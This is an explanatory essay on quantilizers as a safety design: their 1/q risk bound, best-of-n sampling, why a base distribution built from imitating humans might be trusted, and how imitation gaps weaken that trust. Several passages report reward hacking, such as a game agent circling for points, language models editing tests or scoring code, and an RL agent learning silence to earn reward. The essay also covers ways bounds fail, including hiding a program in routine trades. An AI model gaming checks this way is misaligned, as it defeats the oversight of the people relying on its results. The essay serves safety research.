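# Who wrote the demonstrations? Human imitation as the reason to trust a quantilizer's base distribution

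## What is a quantilizer, and why does its safety depend on its base distribution?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks its actions at random from the best-scoring fraction (the top 10%, say) of a distribution of possible actions, called the base distribution. A conventional agent takes the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

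According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, the design addresses a weakness of agents that maximize a score. They can arrive at unintended solutions when the score leaves out something their operators care about. The announcement gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits the damage from such omissions to a fixed multiple of the damage the base distribution would do by itself, so the limit is only useful if the base distribution is already fairly safe.

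### Why maximizing an imperfect score goes wrong

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy score, an imperfect measure of success. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race, but the agent learned to steer in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, as Google DeepMind (2020) recounted.

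Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collected similar cases. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a walk instead grew large legs and fell over, because falling produced the highest velocity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes comparable behavior in language models, which raised their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

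A small numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a score can look reliable and still mislead a maximizer. A model has three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Someone who checked the score on ordinary samples would see almost only A and B, which the score ranks correctly. A maximizer always returns C, the worst of the three.

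Some errors in a score do no harm. For example, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect selection (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). Harm comes from errors that favor particular actions, and these are most likely for rare actions, since few people will have seen the score applied to them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to scores that are accurate only on a model's typical samples, because strong selection moves the choice away from those samples.

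### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer takes a base distribution D that gives each action *a* a probability D(*a*), a proxy score that ranks the actions, and a number *q* between 0 and 1. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities until they reach *q*, and discards the remaining actions. It then draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action's probability would take the total past *q*, only the part needed to reach *q* counts.

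With *q* = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, selection gets stronger and the quantilizer approaches a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution can produce.

For the three outputs above, sampling from the base gives an average true acceptability of 0.74. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 returns A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88. At *q* = 0.1 the share of C rises to 20% and the average falls to 0.80, and at *q* = 0.02 the quantilizer returns only C, for an average of 0.40. So optimizing a flawed score can improve on the base, as long as the agent does not optimize too strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result in a much more general setting. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of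 information about the true goal, but with some proxies a sufficiently constrained agent still improves on the status quo.

### The 1/*q* bound

Write Q(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. Every action it keeps has its base probability divided by *q*, because the kept actions together made up a share *q* of the base and must now add up to 1. An action at the cut gets less than that, and a discarded action gets zero. So for every action

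Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*.

Carey states and proves this as a lemma. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy score does not register, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by *c*(*a*) then keeps its direction. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ D(*a*) *c*(*a*).

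The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of sampling from the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution at *q* = 0.1, and at most 100 times at *q* = 0.01.

This bound does not depend on the proxy score, so it holds however badly the designers chose that score. They also don't need to know which actions carry the hidden cost. No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does, it would break the bound if all the hidden cost came from that action. Any rule that guarantees the bound must therefore keep every action within this cap. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under the cap by giving the top-ranked actions all the probability the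 cap allows.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans. One is harmful, and it has the highest proxy score.

| How the agent chooses | Plans it chooses among | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the base | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random will very likely get a good one. The example of the harmful plan is the worst case for a quantilizer because the plan scores above the cut. If it scored below the cut, the quantilizer would never pick it.

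Taylor's guarantee requires that hidden cost is never negative. Suppose that half of the base's actions do great unseen harm and the other half do equally great unseen good. The base's expected cost is then zero, and so is the supposed limit on the quantilizer's expected cost. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 takes a harmful action every time. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Carey extended her guarantee to cases where the unseen good has a known limit, though with a weaker bound. He also proved that when unseen effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base keeps any guarantee.

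The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes two decisions at *q* = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and with three decisions the factor is 1,000. If the harm comes from the combination of actions, limiting each choice separately gives little protection.

A quantilizer might also build or become something else. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's announcement gives a partial answer, which is that a quantilizer will rarely hand decisions over to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. This answer depends on the base, and it fails if building powerful agents is an everyday action under that base.

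The bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution, D. If 100 of the 1,000 plans in the example were harmful and all of them scored at the top, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do harm every time. The bound allows this because ten times the base's 10% risk is 100%. The derivation also doesn't depend on who or what produced the base, so it would be the same whether D described careful professionals, anonymous strangers or a random number generator. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them, but the reasons for trusting such a base have to come from outside the theorem.

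### Best-of-*n* sampling

Finding the exact top 10% of a base distribution would require ranking every possible action, which is infeasible when the actions are pages of text. GreaterWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, a closely related method, best-of-*n* sampling, is widely used. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as drawing *n* responses from a model, ranking them with a reward function and returning the highest-ranked one.

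Best-of-*n* can select a response only if it appears at least once in the *n* draws, and the probability of that is at most *n* times the response's base probability. This is the same kind of cap that a quantilizer has, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, so the expected hidden cost of best-of-*n* is at most *n* times that of the base distribution.

Beirami and colleagues also derived the exact probability of each response. For the 1,000 plans, their formula gives the harmful plan a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of being chosen from n draws, which is about 1% with 10 draws, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The first two figures nearly match those for the corresponding quantilizers. The third is lower than the maximizer's 100% because 1,000 random draws often miss a one-in-a-thousand plan.

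The two methods differ in detail. About 35% of the time, none of 10 draws falls in the top tenth of the base distribution, so best-of-10 returns something that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would have discarded. When several draws land in the top tenth, best-of-10 takes the highest of them, while a quantilizer would choose at random. A developer who wants a closer match to a quantilizer can draw 1,000 responses and pick one at random from the best 100.

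Researchers often describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another on average. For best-of-*n*, Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that earlier papers had taken to be exact. With *n* = 100, this bound is about 3.6. But a low KL divergence is no substitute for the cap on each action. If the harmful plan's chance rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the other 999 plans are scaled down to make room, the KL divergence is only about 0.37, although the harmful plan has become a hundred times as likely. Wahi argues more generally that a small change in a model's behavior can concentrate probability on an error the model could already easily make.

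*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides supporting evidence from robotics, using models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. In one experiment, the model completed 43.8% of its tasks safely without any selection. The experiment then used soft best-of-*n*, which picks randomly among candidate actions but favors those with higher scores. With 75 candidates each time, the better settings raised the safe completion rate by about 8 to 9 points. Favoring high scores too strongly led to actions whose scores were overestimated, while favoring them too weakly lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for every kind of scoring error, so softer selection helps only modestly.

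### Where a base distribution comes from today

A language model is the obvious candidate for a base distribution because it is already a distribution that developers can sample from. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and it produces a response by sampling one fragment after another. When the response is a plan, a piece of code or a command to a computer, a quantilizer can treat it as an action.

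Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well. A pretrained model can continue almost any text in the manner of its source, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful and may follow a question with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are example responses to prompts. The model becomes more likely to produce similar responses, even to prompts that the demonstrations do not cover. The model saved at the end of this stage is the SFT checkpoint. Many developers then use reinforcement learning to change the model so that it earns higher scores. Those scores are a proxy, and a quantilizer is meant to limit how strongly a proxy is optimized, so the SFT checkpoint is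 a more natural base than the model produced by reinforcement learning.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used to transfer the abilities of a large or slow system to one that takes less compute to run. For example, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to reproduce the results of best-of-*n* sampling without drawing *n* responses for every prompt.

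The demonstrations for an SFT checkpoint can come from three sources. Developers can pay vetted labelers, whom they have screened and instructed, to write them. They can also use text that unvetted authors posted online for their own purposes, or have another model write the demonstrations. In the last case, the demonstrations are synthetic data and the fine-tuning is a form of distillation.

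## Why was human behavior proposed as the base, and what must be true of the humans?

Taylor's example of a base distribution was a set of human actions, each weighted by how likely a person is to perform it. MIRI described a quantilizer built on this base as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The score directs the agent toward good outcomes people might not have thought of, which could make it more useful than a digital copy of a person, while the base keeps it close to strategies people use.

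MIRI illustrates this with an AI whose task is to cure cancer. The AI could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, and that plan might score highly on a carelessly designed measure. Hardly any human would attempt it, so it has a tiny probability in the base distribution and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. MIRI applies the same reasoning to seizing control of resources, which would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

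These two examples rely on different facts about people. Many doctors could make their patients ill and choose not to, so the rarity of such acts is evidence of what doctors value. Most people have never had the means to seize a country's resources, so their not having done it is much weaker evidence of how they would behave if they could.

A human base is also useful because people are competent. If the base instead gave the same probability to every computer program of a certain length, almost all of the programs would do nothing. Sampling from it would be fairly safe, but a useful program might turn up only once in a trillion draws. To get one reliably, the designers would have to set *q* near one in a trillion, and the 1/*q* bound would then allow a trillion times the base's expected hidden cost. Programmers write useful programs all the time, so *q* can be much larger with a human base.

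The cap on each action's probability also limits what the agent can achieve. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-million chance. Taylor proposed a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, to get more of the benefits of maximizing. It requires low impact only within a restricted domain, so the designers must know which domain to protect.

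### If the score is accurate on ordinary behavior

The 1/*q* bound does not depend on the quality of the score. In a January 2016 post listed by GreaterWrong, Taylor also described quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for it.

In this view, the score *g*(*a*) is an estimate of an action's true value *f*(*a*), where doing nothing has a value of zero. The designers assume only that the estimate is accurate on average over the base distribution, with a mean error of at most *k*:

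Σ D(*a*) |*g*(*a*) − *f*(*a*)| ≤ *k*.

In the worst case, every error is an overestimate and all the errors fall on actions the agent favors. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, so its average overestimate is at most *k*/*q*. Its expected true value is therefore at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. No other rule for choosing actions guarantees more than a quantilizer with the right *q*. If even that guarantee is below zero, the agent should do nothing.

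For example, suppose that scores under the base are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the mean error is 0.02.

| *q* | Expected score | Largest possible overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The best setting here is *q* = 0.2. If the mean error were only 0.0002, the best setting would be *q* = 0.02, with a guarantee of 0.98. The designers can safely select more strongly when the score is a better fit for what people ordinarily do.

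The designers could try to measure the score's mean error by sampling human actions and comparing the score with a careful judgment of each one. But a single disastrous action can account for the whole error. If the score overrates one action by 200 points, and people take that action once in 10,000 times, that action adds 0.02 to the mean error. A sample of 1,000 actions would miss it about 90% of the time. So the designers also need some reason to believe that people rarely take disastrous actions that the score rates highly.

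### What a teacher can leave unsaid

Carey expressed a similar requirement in terms of teaching. He divided an agent's performance into an explicit reward U(*a*), which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I(*a*), which covers everything they care about but left out. The base distribution D comes from human demonstrations. Carey called the demonstrations *k*-adequate if their average implicit reward is no worse than −*k*:

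Σ D(*a*) I(*a*) ≥ −*k*.

The idea is that a good teacher may leave a rule out of the instructions but must then follow it in the demonstrations. Suppose a cook gives a kitchen robot demonstrations and a score for speed, but never mentions that knives should not be left near children. If each lapse counts as a loss of 10 and the cook leaves a knife out once in 1,000 meals, the demonstrations have an average implicit loss of 0.01, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has an expected loss of at most 0.1. If the cook leaves one out at one meal in five, and those meals are the fastest, the same quantilizer leaves a knife out every time.

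The cook doesn't need to be able to state the rule, or even be aware of it. This is much of the appeal of human demonstrations, because people follow many rules they would never think to write down. But the method gives little protection against harms that the demonstrators regularly cause and fail to mention. If a whole profession shares a bad habit, adding more demonstrators from that profession won't help.

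Demonstrations also provide little information about actions that no demonstrator takes. Carey proved that if an agent gives any probability to such an action, its performance has no guaranteed minimum, because the action's implicit reward could be arbitrarily low without affecting the average over the demonstrations. This is a problem for some obvious ways of combining imitation with optimization. For example, an agent could add a bonus for human-like behavior to its score and then take the highest-scoring action. When the possible actions form a continuum, any one action has zero probability under the base, so this agent has no guaranteed minimum either.

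### When unscored effects can be good

*k*-adequacy is a condition on an average, and in an average large benefits can cancel out large harms. Carey's theorems show how much this matters. Suppose that no action has an unscored benefit greater than *c*. The quantilizer's expected loss from unscored effects is then at most

*k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The derivation uses each action's shortfall from the best possible implicit reward, *c* − I(*a*). The shortfall is never negative, so the 1/*q* bound applies to it. Its average under the base is at most *c* + *k*, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (*c* + *k*)/*q*. Subtracting *c* gives the formula. With *k* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.1, the limit on the loss is 0.2 if there are no unscored benefits and 9.2 if they can be as large as 1.

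Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on which unscored effects have a limit:

| Unscored harms | Unscored benefits | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantilizing |
| Limited | Unlimited | Imitating or maximizing, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitating |

When harms have a known limit, a maximizer's loss cannot exceed that limit, and an imitator's average loss cannot exceed *k*. Carey showed that a strategy between the two cannot beat the better of these guarantees.

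When harms and benefits both have no limit, even a tiny departure from the demonstrations removes the guarantee. Suppose people take two actions equally often, one with an unscored effect of −M and the other with +M. The effects cancel out, so the demonstrations are *k*-adequate even with *k* = 0. But an agent that takes the harmful action 51% of the time has an average unscored effect of −0.02M, and because M can be any size, the expected loss has no limit.

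An AI that runs a company for years could plausibly be in this position, because ordinary decisions such as whom to hire can have very large benefits or harms. A narrow task that ends with a finished document leaves less room for unseen benefits, so the quantilizer's guarantee is more credible there.

Discarding low-scoring actions can also remove something good that people do without being asked. If the score for a piece of code is its speed, the discarded 90% may include the programs in which people added a safety check. Operators who noticed this could switch the agent off and correct the score, but they can't correct for a benefit that nobody has recognized.

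### Where the spread of actions comes from

A quantilizer needs several actions to choose among, and an accurate model of a person may not provide them. A participant in a 2019 online discussion of quantilizers raised this problem by asking whether machine learning, if it became very good at predicting people, would predict with near certainty what a given person will do in a given situation.

Suppose a model that predicts a person's behavior gives 99% probability to one plan and divides the remaining 1% among other plans, all with higher scores. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 still chooses the usual plan 90% of the time. To avoid that plan, the designers would need to lower *q* to 0.01, which would allow up to 100 times the base's expected hidden cost. A worse predictor would spread its probability more widely, but the person's good character is no reason to trust plans that the model includes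 by mistake.

The reply in that discussion was tentative. People often fail to choose a plan because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they considered it and decided it was bad. So a developer could vary the circumstances slightly and have the model predict what the person would do in each case. The options could appear in a different order, the room could be a little warmer, or the person could have just thought of some random words. The predictions would form a distribution of things the person might easily have done.

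This can also make decisions worse. If the question is whether to wear a jacket, changing the imagined temperature produces an answer to the wrong question. The method seems best suited to changes that affect what comes to mind but not the right answer, and the developer has to know which changes those are for each kind of task.

Pooling the behavior of many people also adds variety, but a quantilizer then selects among people as well as plans. If each of 1,000 people contributes one plan, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses from the ten plans with the highest scores. The people who wrote those ten may be the most skillful or the most willing to cut corners. For a pool to be safe, harmful behavior has to be rare across the whole group; it isn't enough for the average member to be decent.

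### People in unfamiliar situations

The argument so far assumes that the people themselves are safe. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* uses the term for a human counterpart of an AI safety problem. For example, a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office, and a person may likewise cope badly with a situation their experience has not prepared them for. The page quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that has been tested for safety only in a small range of situations.

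Machine learning systems tend to fail when their inputs differ from their training data, or when someone designs an input to mislead them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses, and warned that even a well-intentioned AI could corrupt them by accident.

A comment quoted by Issawiki suggests that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others who are about as powerful as they are, and that this friendliness often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated ordinary friendliness would become unfriendly as its own power grew, even if nobody manipulated it and it never modified itself. The comment calls this a pessimistic thought and gives no data. But the argument for a human base still requires some reason to expect friendliness to last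 as power grows, and good behavior among equals doesn't provide one.

An AI may also have abilities that none of its demonstrators had, such as running as thousands of copies, working without rest, or reading every message in a company. A clerk who has never misused the company's records may have seen only a few of them, with a manager close by. The clerk's conduct is much weaker evidence about an unsupervised agent that can open every file than about other supervised clerks with limited access.

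This objection is strongest for powers that nobody has ever held. It is weaker where people have used the relevant powers and left a record, because designers can check how often people abused them. System administrators, for example, have held wide access to computer networks for decades, and surgeons routinely make decisions on which a life depends.

### Single steps and whole plans

MIRI's announcement also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the bound weakens with each choice. With two decisions at *q* = 0.1, a harmful pair of actions can become up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. Designers can lower that factor to 10 by ranking pairs of actions and choosing from the best tenth. Carey used this approach for tasks with many steps, treating a whole way of behaving as a single action.

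Choosing each step separately is safe enough if the harms of the steps add up, because each step's expected harm, and therefore the total, is at most 1/*q* times what it was under the base. But harm can also come entirely from the combination of steps. Imagine an agent that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 1 and each sale as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. No single trade looks suspicious, and the agent can at most double the probability of any one of them. By doing that every minute, the agent could still write any million-digit program, including a dangerous one.

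The example is contrived, but embezzlement can have the same structure, with a series of payments that each look routine. To rule out such harms, the base has to describe how people carry out whole tasks. This can give strong protection. If a quantilizer selects whole plans with *q* equal to one in a million, any outcome it is certain to cause must have had at least a one-in-a-million chance under the human plans. But whole plans are much harder to collect than single steps. A developer can gather thousands of emails from an office in a day, while a year-long project takes a year to provide one example.

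### The four conditions

The argument for a human base can be put as a chain of probabilities. Let P(H) be the probability that the demonstrators would do some harm H in the AI's situation. Developers can't sample from the people directly, so they train a model to imitate them. Suppose the model makes that harm at most *r* times as likely as the people do. A quantilizer built on the model then does the harm with probability

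Q(H) ≤ *r* P(H) / *q*.

If people do the harm once in 100,000 times and the model does it twice as often, the risk from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is at most 0.2%. If the model does it 100 times as often as people, the limit rises to 10%.

For this to justify trust in a base distribution, four conditions have to hold:

- Harmlessness: these people rarely do the harm in question. A group can meet this condition for one harm and fail it for another, as when careful engineers never sabotage a system but often exaggerate how well it works.
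- Relevance: the developers observed these people in the situations, and with the powers, that the AI will have. If harm can come from a combination of steps, they also observed how people carry out whole tasks.
- Variety: the people's behavior is spread over enough options that the designers can find good ones without making *q* very small. The spread has to come from the people and not from the model's mistakes.
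- Fidelity: the trained model makes rare harmful acts little likelier than the people do. A model can match people closely on common actions and still fail this condition, because a large relative error on a very rare act hardly changes its average accuracy.

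## Does a model trained to imitate trustworthy people inherit their trustworthiness?

Suppose a developer has found ideal demonstrators. They almost never do harm, the developer has watched them in the right situations, and they solve problems in many different ways. Then fidelity is the only one of the four conditions still in doubt. The quantilizer selects from the actions of a model trained to imitate these people, so any harmful action the model adds by mistake is part of the base distribution, even if no demonstrator would take it.

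### A bound with an imitation gap

Let P(*a*) be the probability that the people take action *a*, and D(*a*) the probability that the trained model gives it. The imitation gap between them can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, then turning P into D means moving at most ε of probability from some actions to others. If no action has a hidden cost above C, the move adds at most εC to the expected cost:

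Σ D(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ P(*a*) *c*(*a*) + εC.

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times the left side, so

Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (Σ P(*a*) *c*(*a*) + εC) / *q*.

For example, suppose the only hidden cost is a disaster with a cost of 1, so the expected cost is the probability of the disaster. Suppose also that the people cause it one time in a million, the model is within 0.001 of the people, and *q* is 0.01.

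| Source of risk | Share in the base | Limit after selection |
|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| The imitation gap | 0.1% | 10% |

Almost all of the permitted risk comes from the gap between the model and the demonstrators. Replacing the demonstrators with people who never caused the disaster would lower the limit only from 10.01% to 10%. For the gap to add as little risk as the demonstrators do, the model would have to be within one millionth of them.

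The worst case requires the model's extra 0.1% to fall entirely on disastrous actions with top scores. Most differences between a model and its demonstrators, such as word choice, are harmless. But a quantilizer selects for differences that raise the score, so the average difference is a poor guide to the risk. Once *q* is as small as ε, the bound gives no protection, because every action the quantilizer keeps could be one of the model's mistakes.

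A small gap is hard to achieve for long responses, because the distance for a whole response can be as large as the sum of the average distances at each fragment of text. If a response has 500 fragments and the average distance at each is 0.001, the total can reach 0.5. Keeping the total within 0.001 could require an average distance of two millionths per fragment.

Testing doesn't easily answer the question either, because small samples usually miss rare disasters. To be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million samples without a disaster, drawn from the situations the AI will face.

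Published measurements suggest that gaps can be much larger than 0.001. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models had to predict how a described group of people had divided its answers. The score is based on total variation distance, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than an even guess. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On a question that people split 70 to 30, an even guess is 0.2 away from the actual split, and a score of 40.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.12.

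Newer models may do better, and predicting strangers from a short description is a different task from imitating the people who wrote a model's own demonstrations. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is a more lasting concern. Hu and colleagues found that it improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people differed. An instruction-tuned checkpoint could therefore lose some of the variety that made its demonstrators useful.

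### Why training tolerates the dangerous kind of error

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the responses that people wrote. This amounts to minimizing KL(people‖model), the KL divergence of the people from the model, and does not directly minimize total variation distance. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the people's probability for an action to the model's, averaged over what the people do.

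This measure heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something people often do. An action that people never take doesn't appear in the average, so giving it probability worsens the model's score only by leaving less probability for other actions.

Suppose a group of clerks never delete a customer's records. A model imitates them perfectly except that it deletes the records 1% of the time. KL(people‖model) is only about 0.01, but KL(model‖people) is infinite because the model sometimes does something the people never do. If deleting records gets the highest score, a quantilizer built on this model with *q* = 0.01 deletes them every time.

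*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what this asymmetry means for agents that maximize a reward while staying close to a base model. Developers commonly fine-tune language models this way, using a penalty or limit on KL(agent‖base model). They hope that an agent close to the model will also be close to the people the model imitates. But training keeps KL(people‖base model) small, and even when both divergences are arbitrarily small, KL(agent‖people) can be infinite. For example, an agent that exactly copies the model of the clerks satisfies any limit on KL(agent‖base model) and still deletes records.

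### What an ideal imitator predicts in a new situation

To examine whether more data and a better learning method would solve the problem, Cohen and colleagues considered an idealized learner, a Bayesian predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of how people behave. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the data. The predictor's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

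Their theorem concerns the moment when an event E happens for the first time. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the people so far. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a plan with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
2. The variant needs extra code to recognize E, calculate the reward and carry out the search. If this takes Δ bits, the variant's initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
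3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the high-reward plan.
5. An agent that switches to this plan therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ bits.

The limit of Δ bits doesn't depend on how well the people behaved or how many of their actions the predictor saw. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly. An agent with a fixed KL allowance can imitate people closely until a simple new event occurs, then use the allowance to act differently from them. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

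The predictor's reasoning is correct here. It has no data on how people respond to E, so it assigns probability to many possible behaviors, with more on simple ones. "Search for the plan with the most reward" counts as simple because its description is short, even if the plan itself is elaborate and no person would follow it.

### The silent teacher

No real model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes.

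Mixtral was also the agent's base model. The design of the agent's network limited its KL divergence over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats, the unit used when KL divergence is calculated with natural logarithms. The researchers did three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward.

The agents learned to say nothing, because each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a steady reward of 0.5. An agent allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model had enough to switch to silence, and after that the base model assigned further silence a high probability. This agent also learned to leave fewer blank lines, which made room for more rewards. The agent allowed 10 nats used almost all of them moving toward silence and succeeded only part of the time.

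When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. When conversations were twice as long but the total divergence allowed was the same, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. A small divergence per word therefore gives little assurance in a long conversation.

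An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible, though nobody counted, that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data would have a teacher who repeatedly met a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model was trained to imitate. The experiment supports the claim that a base model makes some simple, unhumanlike behavior too easy to reach. It doesn't confirm that the plans that earn the most reward are generally simple, and the agent's condescending silence was far from catastrophic.

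### How much of this applies to quantilizers

The results are about KL limits, and a quantilizer's limit is stricter because it caps each action's probability at 1/*q* times its probability under the base distribution. At *q* = 0.01, this cap keeps the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base to at most log(1/*q*), or 4.6 nats. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, an agent limited only to 4.6 nats of KL divergence can raise that probability to about 38%, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.01%.

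The same applies to silence. If a silent conversation has a probability of one in 22,000 under the base model, a quantilizer that selects whole conversations with *q* = 0.01 will produce a silent conversation less than 0.5% of the time.

However, the theorem's proof is directly relevant to quantilizers. It shows that the ideal predictor gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward plan gives it, so a quantilizer's cap permits that plan in full once *q* is 2^−Δ or less. If Δ were 10 bits, this would happen at about *q* = 0.001. If Δ were 100 bits, *q* would have to be below one in 10^30, and no developer would select that strongly in a single choice.

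Cohen and colleagues don't give a practical value for Δ. A large Δ also doesn't prove that the plan is rare, because the theorem gives only a minimum for its probability. But a quantilizer that chooses once among whole plans, with a moderate *q*, avoids the specific failure that the theorem establishes for KL limits. An agent that quantilizes every step separately is much more vulnerable to that failure, because at *q* = 0.1, about 30 steps can make a sequence of actions 10^30 times as likely as under the base.

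Limiting the agent's total variation distance from the base would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the base is a perfect copy of trusted people. With a limit of 0.1, it could give almost 10% probability to a plan to which the base gave almost none. A small imitation gap leaves a similar risk, because a model within 0.001 of its demonstrators in total variation distance may have put the entire 0.001 on one terrible plan.

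### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had described. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over its explanations of the demonstrator, but this imitator keeps only the most credible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Since the explanations disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

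Suppose two explanations of a person remain credible:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Explanation 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

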